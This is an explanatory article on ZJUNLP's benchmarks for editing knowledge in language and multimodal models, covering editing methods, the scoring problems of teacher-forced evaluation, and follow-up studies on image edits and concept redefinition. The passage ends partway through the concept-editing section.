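# ZJUNLP's studies of editing multimodal models, concepts and personality

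## What is knowledge editing, and why try it on more than facts?

Knowledge editing aims to change one chosen piece of a trained language model's behaviour cheaply, without retraining the model or affecting the rest of its behaviour. Some of the factual knowledge a model learns from its training text is wrong from the start or goes out of date. Retraining a large model is expensive, and further training on a handful of new facts can make it lose others. After a successful edit, the model might name the new president instead of the old one and answer other questions as before.

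Early work applied knowledge editing almost exclusively to single facts. In 2023 and 2024, ZJUNLP, a research group at Zhejiang University in China, built three benchmarks (sets of test items with fixed scoring rules) to find out whether editing also works on a model's answers about images, its definitions of concepts and the personality it shows in its opinions.

### One edit and the tests for it

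A typical factual edit comes from CounterFact, a dataset that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reprints one CounterFact item. The prompt is "What is the twin city of Wellington? It is", and the edit changes the answer from Sydney to Sheffield. Like all of CounterFact's new answers, Sheffield is false, so a model is unlikely to have learned it from its training text. If the model answers Sheffield after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the cause. The other standard dataset, zsRE, contains true facts.

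Three tests are standard. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact input used for the edit, here the Wellington prompt. Generality (some papers write "generalization") is how often the edit also holds for equivalent inputs, such as "Wellington is a twin city of". Locality is how often the answers to unrelated inputs, here "What is the twin city of Chicago? It is", stay the same. The listed answer for Chicago is also Sydney, so an edit that taught the model to write Sheffield after any question about twin cities would fail the locality test.

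Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, put the ideal into one formula:

$$
f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f_b(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}
$$

Here $f_b$ is the base model, $f_e$ the edited model, $x$ an input and $y_e$ the new answer. The scope is the set of inputs that the edit should affect. Reliability and generality are each the share of test inputs for which the upper line holds, and locality is the share for which the lower line holds. Locality therefore measures whether answers stay the same, regardless of whether they are correct. If the base model gave a wrong twin city for Chicago, the edited model has to give the same wrong one.

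Deciding what belongs in the scope is harder than the formula makes it look. The reprinted item gives "People in Wellington's twin city speak the language of" as a rewording of the Wellington question, but it is a different question, whose answer is a language. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) lists the same sentence about Lyon separately from true rewordings such as "Lyon is a twin city of". Questions that depend on the edited fact belong to another test, portability, which checks whether the model can use its new knowledge elsewhere. The language question would be a poor test of portability too, since people speak English in both Sydney and Sheffield and the correct answer is the same whether or not the edit worked. Asking which country Wellington's twin city is in would be better, because the answer differs between the two cities.

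Definitions also vary between papers. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) defines generality as agreement between the edited model's answers to the original input and to a reworded version. Under a literal reading, a model could score well even if the edit had failed completely, as long as it gave the same answer to both inputs.

### How the methods work

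Fine-tuning is the simplest method. The editor continues ordinary training on the new answer until the model produces it, usually adjusting a single layer and stopping early to limit damage to the model's other answers.

Knowledge Editor and MEND train a second network in advance to turn an edit into a change in the model's weights. In Knowledge Editor, this network predicts the weight update directly, under a constraint that keeps other behaviour stable. MEND starts from the gradient, the adjustment that fine-tuning would have made, breaks it into a compact low-rank form and transforms it into a more local update.

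ROME and MEMIT first look for where the model recalls the fact. The researcher runs the prompt once normally and once with random noise on the tokens of the subject, Wellington, which lowers the probability of the right answer. The researcher then restores the original internal activations one position and one layer at a time and checks which restorations raise that probability again. This way, Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT models largely to the feed-forward modules of the middle layers, which transform each token's representation separately. ROME treats one such module as a store of keys and values and writes the new association into it with a small (rank-one) change to its weights. MEMIT uses the same localization but spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once.

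SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and stores edits in an external memory. A small classifier checks whether a new input falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a small separate model answers using the input and that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

Two methods change only the model's input. PROMPT puts the new information before the question, so the model reads, for example, that Wellington's twin city is Sheffield just before answering. IKE adds worked examples of other edits, choosing those most similar to the new fact and putting the closest one last. With both methods, the model goes back to its old answers whenever the extra text is missing.

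### What a high score shows

Most editing papers have scored their edits by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) after being given the correct preceding tokens. In free generation, the model writes its whole answer unaided, and the scorer judges the result. For example, suppose an edit should make a model answer "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edit has failed and the model still tends to answer Einstein. Suppose also that each word counts as one token.

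| Step | Teacher forcing: answer so far | Next token | Free generation: answer so far | Next token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (nothing) | Albert (wrong) | (nothing) | Albert |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad (right) | Albert | Einstein |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen (right) | Albert Einstein | (stops) |

This failed edit scores zero under free generation but two thirds under teacher forcing, because the scorer replaces the wrong first name and almost any model trained on text about physics will continue "Wilhelm Conrad" correctly. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so the score covers only three tokens and not what the model would have written next.

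Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this matters. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 items from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited in the right answers to questions a model got wrong, one at a time. They then asked the questions again as researchers normally do when testing question answering, giving the model a task instruction, letting it generate freely, and using another language model as judge. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the conventional scoring for model editing. Single-layer fine-tuning did best with 61.1%, followed by ROME with 58.5% and MEMIT with 55.2%. MEND scored 33.3%, and GRACE, which keeps its edits in an added module, scored 1.2%. On zsRE, changing only the evaluation also lowered the average over three models, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so harder questions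 do not explain the drop.

Controlled experiments by Yang and colleagues on Llama-3-8b show more precisely where the scores drop. When the model gets a bare question and its output is cut to the length of the target, switching from teacher forcing to free generation lowers ROME's score by less than two points (98.5% to 96.7%). With a task instruction before the question, the drop is about eight points. The largest drop comes from letting the model generate until it stops by itself, which on bare questions lowers ROME from 95.4% to 47.8% and single-layer fine-tuning from 100% to 20.2%. On the Röntgen question, for example, the edited model wrote the full name correctly and then kept repeating it. In other cases it added something irrelevant or false. Part of the gap therefore comes from models that produce the new answer but fail to stop. Nobody would want to use such a model, but someone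 who only wants to know whether it learned the new fact might fairly count some of those edits as successes.

All of these figures come from single edits to a fresh model. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, average reliability across methods fell to about 10%. Single-layer fine-tuning, at 40.5%, accounted for most of that average. They did not test prompt-based methods, which they say may do better on such questions.

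In April 2026, Gu, Huang and colleagues reported a harsher result in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They wrote 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three recent weight-changing methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They then gave the edited model a multiple-choice question that listed both the old answer and the new one, in some runs with a third option for "uncertain". They use the term "surface compliance" for a model that gives the new answer when writing freely but does not pick it from the list. In one example, the edited model writes that Superman belongs to the DC Universe, then goes back to its original answer, "New Gods", when it has to choose.

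| Model | New answer, teacher-forced (%) | New answer, free generation (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

In the top row, the unedited model scores nearly 50% under teacher forcing, although it generates those answers on its own less than a fifth of the time. RLEdit and UltraEdit barely change the model's choices. Gu and colleagues' discussion places both below the unedited model, which does not match the figures here, but the effect is close to zero either way. RLEdit fails despite changing the probabilities a lot. After its edits, the new answer's log-probability exceeds the old one's by 8.17 on average, a ratio of about 3,500 to 1 if the logarithm is natural, yet the model still does not choose the new answer in more than half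 of cases.

AlphaEdit is the exception, but it disturbs unrelated answers more than the other two, and scores on general benchmarks fall as its edits accumulate. Its edits are also hard to redo. After Gu and colleagues overwrote the 1,000 facts with false ones and then wrote the originals back in, the model chose the originals 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4%.

It is less clear that the multiple-choice test reveals what a model "really" believes, which is how Gu and colleagues present it. Picking a letter after reading both answers is another behaviour with its own quirks, and it is not obviously a truer sign of belief than the written answer. Both studies also used models of at most eight billion parameters, which is small for 2026. It still seems safe to draw the narrower conclusion that a reliability score near 100% under teacher forcing means the model ranks each token of the new answer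 first when given the tokens before it. Separate tests are needed to show whether the model will write that answer, stop after it, or prefer it to the old one.

The problem with teacher-forced scoring grows with the length of the answer. Most zsRE targets have fewer than ten tokens, but the definitions in ConceptEdit, ZJUNLP's benchmark for concepts, average 13, and the opinions in PersonalityEdit, its benchmark for personality, average 42. When the scorer tests the last token of a 42-token opinion, it has already given the model the 41 preceding tokens of the reference answer.

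### What a single fact leaves out

CounterFact and zsRE both represent a piece of knowledge as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Wellington, twin city, Sydney). Editing the fact means replacing the object. This form is convenient because the answer is usually a name, ROME can locate the subject in the prompt, and a few rewordings of the prompt cover most of the edit's scope.

Much of what a model does doesn't fit into a subject-relation-object triple. The triple has no place for an image, and when a multimodal model calls a barrier a ladder, the error may come from the part that processes the image or the part that writes the text. A class such as "publisher" has many members, so a new definition should change the answers about every company that used to count as one. A manner of speaking has no object at all, because a model can say many anxious things about the band Coldplay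 and none of them is the correct answer.

ZJUNLP's benchmarks address these gaps. The group, also called the Knowledge Engine Lab, works on language models and on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. Ningyu Zhang, an associate professor there, is an author of all three benchmark papers. The group also maintains an open-source toolkit, which *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a common framework for editing methods. A user picks a model and a method, supplies a prompt and the new answer, and gets back the edited model and its scores. Yang and colleagues also used this toolkit for their critical tests. *EasyEdit2* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to steering, which changes a model's behaviour while it runs, either through a prompt or by adding a vector to its internal activations.

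According to the documentation for the EasyEdit toolkit, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, the group released the paper on MMEdit, the benchmark for images, on 13 October 2023, and it was accepted at that year's EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. PersonalityEdit came out as a preprint in 2023. ConceptEdit followed in March 2024, and Wang and colleagues published it that November in the *Findings* of EMNLP 2024, a companion to the main proceedings. In March 2025, EasyEdit's maintainers added the stricter evaluation of Yang and colleagues alongside the teacher-forced scoring that the toolkit had used until then.

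## Can a model's mistakes about images be edited away?

The multimodal models in these studies are language models joined to a vision module so that they can answer questions about pictures. Cheng and colleagues edited two of them, BLIP-2 OPT (3.8 billion parameters) and MiniGPT-4 (7.3 billion). In both, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small connecting module, the Q-Former, converts those vectors into a form the language model can use alongside the question. The language model, OPT in the first and Vicuna in the second, then writes the answer. MiniGPT-4 also has a projection layer that fits the Q-Former's output to Vicuna.

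When a multimodal model misidentifies an object, such as calling a barrier a ladder, the encoder may have lost the detail that tells the two apart, the connecting module may have failed to pass it on, or the language model may have received it and still chosen the wrong word. Cheng and colleagues compare this with people, who may misname a colour because they are colour-blind or because they misspeak. Editing the language model can produce the word "barrier" in all three cases, but it repairs the fault only if the language model caused it.

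### How MMEdit tests an edit

MMEdit's two tasks are visual question answering, with 6,346 training items and 2,093 test items, and image captioning, with 2,849 and 1,000. The training items are for methods that need examples before they can edit, such as MEND and IKE. Cheng and colleagues drew the edits from two standard datasets, VQAv2 and COCO Caption, choosing items the model handled badly. An MMEdit edit therefore corrects a real mistake, unlike edits in CounterFact, which insert falsehoods.

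Generality and locality each come in a text version and an image version:

| Test | Input after the edit | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text generality | Same image, reworded question | Rewordings by the language model ChatGLM; for captions, 20 handwritten prompts |
| Image generality | Same question, new image of the same scene | Pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from COCO captions |
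| Text locality | Unrelated question without an image | 4,289 items from Natural Questions |
| Image locality | Unrelated question about an unrelated image | 5,046 items from OK-VQA |

The image generality test has a weakness because a generated picture preserves only what the caption mentions. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many skyscrapers are in a photo. A picture generated from a caption about a city skyline could easily contain a different number, which would make the expected answer wrong for the new picture.

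### MEND against the rest

Several methods could install the new answer, but they differ widely in how well they preserve the model's answers to unrelated image questions. In the paper's revised results from April 2024, MEND gives exactly the new answer to 98.5% of the edited BLIP-2 questions (reliability) and keeps 96.7% of the answers to unrelated image questions (image locality). SERAC has a reliability of 99.9% but an image locality of 2.9%. An earlier version of the paper has slightly different figures but the same pattern. In that version, IKE has a reliability of 99.95% and an image locality of 1.9%, and fine-tuning the language model's last layer does badly on both (58.7% and 3.1%).

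SERAC's low image locality seems odd at first, because SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and has perfect text locality. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any constraint on image locality. Presumably SERAC's classifier accepts almost any question that comes with a picture. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) again found that SERAC had high reliability and very low image locality on MMEdit's questions, and that no earlier method did well on every measure.

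Results for captions depend heavily on the scoring rule. In the revised results, Knowledge Editor produces the exact target caption for 0.3% of BLIP-2's items, yet its token accuracy is 50.5%. Exact match counts a caption as a failure if one token is wrong, while token accuracy gives credit for every matching token, including words like "a" and "on" that an unedited model would probably have predicted too. Exact match is the better guide for someone who wants the caption corrected.

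Cheng and colleagues call the overall effect of editing "barely satisfactory". That fairly describes fine-tuning, IKE and SERAC, but it understates MEND's results. Even where MEND was weaker in the earlier version, such as on BLIP-2 captions, its reliability was 96.1% and its image locality 70.8%. By the benchmark's own measures, MEND had come close to solving the question-answering task. Later researchers who criticized those measures mostly argued that they were not demanding enough.

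### Editing the vision side or the language side

On BLIP-2 questions, MEND's reliability is 99.4% when it edits the language module and 65.2% when it edits the vision module. The earlier version gave 92.6% and 14.1%. The gap shrank from 78 points to 34 between versions, so its exact size deserves little weight.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the architecture. A change to the last layer of the language model acts directly on the output, while a change on the vision side affects only the language model's input. They add that the multimodal model may store visual and textual knowledge in separate parameters, and most of the parameters belong to the language model.

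There are reasons for caution here. The "vision module" edited in the experiment was the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and the projection layer in MiniGPT-4, so the experiment compares these connecting parts with the language model and leaves the image encoder untouched. The architectural explanation should also apply to fine-tuning, but in the earlier version's main results, fine-tuning the Q-Former did slightly better than fine-tuning the language model on BLIP-2 (61.0% against 58.7%) and much better on MiniGPT-4 (36.3% against 0.1%). However, the 36.3% score fell to 0.3% on reworded questions.

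The comparison also groups together errors with different causes. *MC-MKE* (2024), a benchmark that separates types of multimodal error, found that editing the component responsible for an error sometimes works better. If many of MMEdit's errors came from the language model, edits to the vision side would look weak partly because they changed the wrong component.

### Driving scenes

ZJUNLP returned to images with *ADS-Edit* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 3,979 training and 1,078 test items collected from three existing driving datasets. The items use single images, sets of six camera views or five-frame videos. Some questions are about what is on the road, some require knowledge of traffic rules, and others are about what the driver should do next. For image generality, the team used real scenes rather than generated pictures. They paired scenes that had the same question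 and answer, assuming that these would look alike, and checked 20% of the pairs by hand.

ZJUNLP tested four methods: prompting, AdaLoRA, GRACE and WISE. AdaLoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning. GRACE stores the internal activation that an edited input produces, together with a replacement value, which it uses only when a new input's activation is very close to the stored one. WISE writes edits into a copy of one of the model's weight matrices and routes each input through either the copy or the original.

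The team scored single edits both by teacher forcing and by free generation, with another language model as judge. Reliability (%) came out as follows:

| Method | LLaVA-OneVision, teacher-forced | LLaVA-OneVision, free | Qwen2-VL, teacher-forced | Qwen2-VL, free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 97.7 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
| AdaLoRA | 78.0 | 56.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 | 51.7 |
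| WISE | 99.1 | 76.0 | 94.2 | 63.0 |

Under free generation, prompting moves from third place to first on both models. Its score rises because the model often expresses the right answer in other words, which token-by-token scoring marks as wrong. The other three methods' scores all fall. But on LLaVA-OneVision, the answer inserted by prompting also disturbs the model's responses to most unrelated text questions. This effect is largely missed under teacher forcing, where text locality is 84.5%, compared with 11.9% under free generation.

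Even the lower free-generation scores may overstate how well the methods work. GRACE rarely applies an edit to a reworded question, yet the judge accepted 45.8% of its answers to reworded questions on LLaVA-OneVision and 48.0% on Qwen2-VL. The most likely explanation is that the unedited models could already answer nearly half of the questions, since the team, unlike Cheng and colleagues, did not limit the test to questions the models got wrong. WISE's 63.0% on Qwen2-VL would then be a modest gain over the unedited model.

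ADS-Edit's experiments edit only the language part of the model, on the assumption that the vision part supplies reliable information. This is sensible when the model gets a traffic rule wrong, but if it fails to detect a cyclist, the edit teaches it to answer "cyclist" without helping it detect one. The team also found cases where editing the language part with WISE worsened the model's answers about unrelated images.

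### Edited models that ignore the image

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, tested whether an edited model still uses the picture. In their example, an edit makes the model answer "black" when asked about the colour of a boy's shoes. The edited model still answers "black" when given a similar question with a picture of yellow shoes, or with no picture at all. They use the term "transient blindness" for this failure, in which the model responds to text that resembles the edit without using the image.

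MMEdit's image locality test cannot detect this, because both its question and its image are unrelated to the edit. Han and colleagues' framework, De-VQA, reuses MMEdit's questions and builds near misses around each one. It combines the edited question with an unrelated image or with none, and it looks up the most similar question in the dataset whose correct answer differs from the new one. The score is the share of these inputs for which the model does *not* give the new answer, so higher is better. These are results for BLIP-2, in percent:

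| Method | Reliability | Image locality (usual test) | Edited question, unrelated image | Edited question, no image | Similar question, its own image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 100.0 | 19.3 | 4.7 | 22.5 | 13.9 |
| Fine-tuning, Q-Former | 67.3 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 73.4 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 27.9 | 0.4 |
| MEND | 99.9 | 95.6 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 58.7 |
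| LTE | 100.0 | 88.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 | 61.3 |
| T-Patcher | 85.5 | 44.1 | 38.5 | 22.3 | 58.2 |

LTE trains a model in advance to follow edits that later appear in its prompt, and T-Patcher adds a few new neurons for each edit. MEND performs clearly best on MMEdit. A model edited with MEND gives the new answer 93% of the time when the edited question comes with an unrelated picture.

Some of these columns are weaker evidence against the editing methods than others. Without a picture, any answer about the boy's shoes is a guess, so "black" contradicts nothing. A question about shoes paired with a picture of a kitchen has no right answer either. The last column is better evidence because the picture belongs to the question and the new answer is known to be wrong. MEND still gives that answer about 41% of the time, and SERAC almost always. Failed edits also score well on these tests, since an edit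 that never took hold cannot spread. This probably explains some of the Q-Former's better scores, but its score without an image is perfect because a text-only question never passes through the Q-Former.

Han and colleagues then traced which tokens most influenced the model's output. After a MEND edit, image tokens lost influence in the top layers, where the edit had been made. They also measured how far the edit shifted the model's output distribution at image tokens and at text tokens. For BLIP-2 on near-miss inputs, the shift at image tokens was about 2% of the shift at text tokens.

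Their remedy adds a term to MEND's training objective:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{e} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{loc} + \lambda_3\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)
$$

The first term rewards the new answer, and the second preserves answers to unrelated inputs. The added third term penalizes any difference between the original model's output distribution $p_\theta$ and the edited model's $p_{\theta'}$ on near-miss inputs $x$. On BLIP-2, the score for the edited question with an unrelated image rises from 7.0% to 48.5%, and the score for a similar question with its own image rises from 58.7% to 76.4%.

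Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the method trains on the same three kinds of input shown in the last three columns above. Asking a similar question about the edited image is a fairer test, because the method did not train on that kind of input. The score on this test rises from 1.5% to 36.5%, so the improvement carries over, though the model still answers most of these questions incorrectly. The method also lowers ordinary image locality from 95.6% to 80.5%.

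### Recognizing a thing and knowing about it

De-VQA checks whether an edit spreads too far, while two other objections to MMEdit concern whether an edit spreads far enough. *MME-Survey* (2024) pointed out that synthetic images may not reflect how a model performs on real ones, and that MMEdit does not adequately test portability. It named a newer benchmark, VLKEB, as a response. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) raised the same objections and tested current models on its own benchmark, CulturalBind.

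CulturalBind contains 3,216 real photographs of 1,090 foods, instruments, festivals and other culture-specific things from 14 regions. One is the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument. An edit teaches the model to name it in one photo. The image generality test uses a photo of a different nadaswaram, perhaps of another make and in another setting. For image portability, the model sees the photo used in the edit and has to answer a factual question that doesn't name the instrument, such as where people commonly play it at weddings. For text portability, it has to describe what a nadaswaram looks like without seeing a picture.

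Before any editing, the models could often describe a concept when given its name but not recognize it in a photo. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters could describe 82.8% of the concepts from their names but scored 43.1% at naming them from photos. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 90.5% and 44.6%. Many of the recognition mistakes are therefore failures to connect a picture with information the model already has, and it would be reasonable to hope that one edit supplying the name would make the rest of that information available.

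It does not. These are the results of single edits on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, covering 864 recognition failures, in percent:

| Method | Reliability | Image generality | Image locality | Image portability | Text portability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, connecting module | 98.7 | 22.6 | 78.2 | 20.6 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 100.0 | 70.3 | 84.4 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
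| IKE | 96.8 | 96.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 | 20.7 |
| MEND | 93.1 | 85.9 | 80.8 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 6.4 | 99.2 | 17.0 | 21.3 |
| WISE, routing by text | 100.0 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 14.2 | 17.3 |
| WISE, routing by image | 86.6 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 15.2 | 19.3 |

Every method usually corrects the model's answer about the edited photo. MEND again offers one of the better compromises, and IKE again disturbs unrelated answers. With a current model, plain fine-tuning of the connecting module reaches 98.7% reliability, but the correction carries over to other photos of the same thing less than a quarter of the time. This complicates Cheng and colleagues' finding that the vision side is harder to edit.

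Portability is low, between 7% and 28% across all methods and the three models tested. A text-only question bypasses the connecting module, so the 21.3% in the first row of the text column is in effect the unedited model's score, and no method scores higher. Nikandrou and colleagues compared a sample of answers before and after editing. Most had not changed, and the edits had damaged roughly as many answers as they had corrected.

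An edit that supplies only a name cannot teach the model facts it never learned, so a perfect score was not possible. Across the whole benchmark, the same Qwen3-VL answers only 39.3% of the factual questions even when they name the concept, and image portability after editing stays well below that. Nikandrou and colleagues offer a possible reason from other researchers' work on the internals of such models. The identity of a pictured thing may become available only in deeper layers than those that recall facts about it. Most of the methods edit the second half of the language model, which could correct the name too late for the model to recall those facts. Consistent with this, fine-tuning the connecting module, which comes before the language model's layers, gives better image portability than fine-tuning the language model, but only by two to five points.

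A model in use would need many such corrections. Nikandrou and colleagues applied up to 250 edits in a row. They left out IKE, which cannot accumulate edits, and MEND, whose editing network learns from the original weights and becomes unreliable once they change. Performance had already dropped sharply by the 50th edit. After all the edits to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning the connecting module left a reliability of 53.6% on the latest quarter of the edits but only 8.8% on the earliest, which shows that the model forgot earlier edits. Fine-tuning the language model gave 54.4% and 19.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that this method collapses to nearly zero by the 250th edit. WISE with text routing did about equally badly on both quarters (24.8% and 29.6%), which suggests that its edits interfere with one another. GRACE's average score looks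 stable only because the method keeps preserving unrelated answers, while its edits don't carry over to new photos.

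## Does redefining a concept change what the model says about its members?

Nikandrou and colleagues describe the edits in CulturalBind as concept-level, citing ConceptEdit, because one correction should hold for every nadaswaram. ConceptEdit's own edits change the definition attached to a name. When the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006, anyone who accepted the new definition could work out that Pluto was no longer a planet, without learning it as a separate fact. Wang and colleagues built ConceptEdit to find out whether edited language models can also draw such conclusions from a changed definition.

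### Giving a concept another concept's definition

In ConceptEdit, a concept $C = (c, d)$ consists of a name $c$ and a definition $d$. An edit keeps the name but replaces the definition with that of another concept, giving $C^* = (c, d^*)$. One item edits "military person", defined as "those who serve as part of an organized armed military force". One version of the edit substitutes the definition of "jockey" ("someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing"), and the other substitutes the definition of "settlement" ("place of any size, in which people live").

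Jockeys and military people share a superclass, the highest category above them in the hierarchy, while settlements belong to a different one. Each concept has one edit that uses a definition from its own superclass and one that uses a definition from another. After the jockey edit, the model should complete "The definition of military person is" with the definition of a jockey, and it should no longer classify the American general Earle Wheeler as a military person. These swaps are stranger than the redefinition of "planet", which kept most of the old members. Their strangeness makes it easy to tell whether the edit caused a new answer, but a model might handle a sensible revision quite differently.

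The concepts come from DBpedia, a public database that sorts things into a tree of classes. Wang and colleagues started from 783 classes in an earlier dataset, with up to 20 randomly chosen members each, and dropped the classes that had no members. This left 452 concepts with 8,767 members under 22 superclasses. DBpedia lacks definitions, so the team took them from Wikidata, another public knowledge base, and replaced unclear ones by hand. GPT-4 wrote 20 rewordings of the prompt for the generality test. To pass the locality test, the model has to define an unrelated concept, such as bacteria, as it did before the edit.

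The member lists contain some errors, such as an infantry regiment and a civil war listed under "military person". To make sure that a model could identify the members it would have to reclassify, the team first asked it whether they belonged to the category. If it identified none of them, it had to generate a member itself.

### Measuring definitions and membership

ConceptEdit adds two measures to the usual three. Instance Change tests whether the model stops placing a known member in the category:

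$$
\text{Instance Change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\big(I_{\theta}(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)\big)
$$

Here $t$ is a member, $N$ is the number of members tested, and $I$ is 1 if the model says $t$ belongs to the category and 0 if it says no. The first term comes from the original model $\theta$ and the second from the edited model $\theta_e$. A member that the model accepts only before the edit adds 1 to the sum, and one that it accepts only after the edit subtracts 1. The paper's formula applies another indicator function to the difference, which would rule out negative scores. Since the paper reports some negative scores, the team presumably computed the average shown here. The published scores are multiples of 1/452, so they seem to use one member per concept, although the benchmark has an average of 19.

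Concept Consistency lets the edited model write a definition $g$ freely and has GPT-4 compare it with the new and the old one:

$$
H(g, d^*, d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is close to the new definition } d^* \\ 0 & \text{if } g \text{ is close to neither} \\ -1 & \text{if } g \text{ is close to the old definition } d \end{cases}
$$

This avoids the credit that teacher-forced scoring gives for continuing a reference answer. To check GPT-4's judgments, a graduate student judged 50 definitions and disagreed with GPT-4 on three. The two agreed on all 25 that matched the new definition.

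### New definitions, old members

Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and PROMPT on GPT2-XL, GPT-J, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, resetting the model after each edit. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, in percent. All columns except the last are for edits within a superclass:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Instance Change | Instance Change, different superclass |
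| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 89.6 | 84.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 78.5 | 89.9 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
| PROMPT | 89.2 | 87.4 | 76.9 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Fine-tuning changes definitions best, with a reliability of 100% and the best Concept Consistency. Despite that reliability, only 366 of the 452 generated definitions were close to the new one, and 71 were close to the old one. Only three of the 452 members left their category, so a model edited this way can define a military person as someone who rides racehorses and still count Wheeler as a military person. ROME is worse at changing definitions but removes 148 members from their categories.

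MEMIT's 35.6% is the highest Instance Change on any of the four models. The ranking of the methods also varies by model. On GPT-J, fine-tuning within a superclass removes 19.2% of members, more than ROME or MEMIT, while on Mistral it removes none.

PROMPT's scores on GPT-J are negative, at −18.1% within a superclass and −17.7% across superclasses. Wang and colleagues trace this to the members GPT-J had to supply itself. The model sometimes classified a member it had supplied as not belonging to the concept before the edit and as belonging afterwards, which subtracts from the score. At least 82 members must have made this change to produce −18.1%.

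*RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) retested the same 452 concepts, using only members that all the models recognized beforehand. PROMPT then scored 0.4% and 0.9% on GPT-J. *RelEdit*'s version of the measure uses only the answer after the edit, so it cannot go below zero, but scores this close to zero still mean that almost every member stayed in its concept. Within a superclass, ROME's score on GPT-J rose from 14.2% to 32.7%, so the faulty members had probably lowered the other methods' scores too.

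### What a dropped member shows

Instance Change assumes that no old member fits the new definition, which is sometimes false. One of the paper's edits redefines the concept of a beach volleyball player as "prospective recipient of an award or position". Many beach volleyball players are up for an award, so a model that fully reflected the edit could correctly still classify them as members, and Instance Change would count that as a failure. Such overlap should be rarer between superclasses; for example, no general is a settlement. But the scores for edits across superclasses are only slightly higher for ROME and MEMIT and slightly lower for the other two methods, so overlap probably explains little of the shortfall.

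The yes/no prompt is another possible problem. It gives two worked examples before the question. The first answers yes to whether FrancoAngeli, an Italian publishing house, belongs to the category "publisher". The second answers no to whether another publishing house belongs to "people". When the edited concept is "publisher", the first example contradicts the edit. For the other concepts, both examples still suggest that the task is to sort things by their ordinary meanings. PROMPT may be affected most, because the examples come between its new definition and the question. This is an inference from the published template, since Wang and colleagues did not report results without the examples. It also doesn't explain why ROME and fine-tuning score so differently with the same prompt.

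A "no" after the edit is ambiguous as well. The model may have adopted the new definition, or the edit may only have weakened the link between the category and its old members. Niu and colleagues provide a way to tell these apart by asking whether the model now admits the new definition's members. If "island" means an American football player, the footballer Adam Bisnowaty should count as an island. They call this test portability. Their results for edits within a superclass, in percent, include MICE, their own method, which stores new definitions in a memory and has the model consult them before answering:

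| Method | LLaMA-2: old members dropped | LLaMA-2: new members admitted | Mistral: old members dropped | Mistral: new members admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 15.9 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 50.7 |
| MEND | 14.4 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| ROME | 40.7 | 19.5 | 10.6 | 78.3 |
| MEMIT | 34.1 | 25.7 | 16.6 | 65.0 |
| PROMPT | 6.9 | 38.5 | 0.4 | 94.3 |
| MICE | 18.3 | 45.6 | 6.2 | 95.5 |

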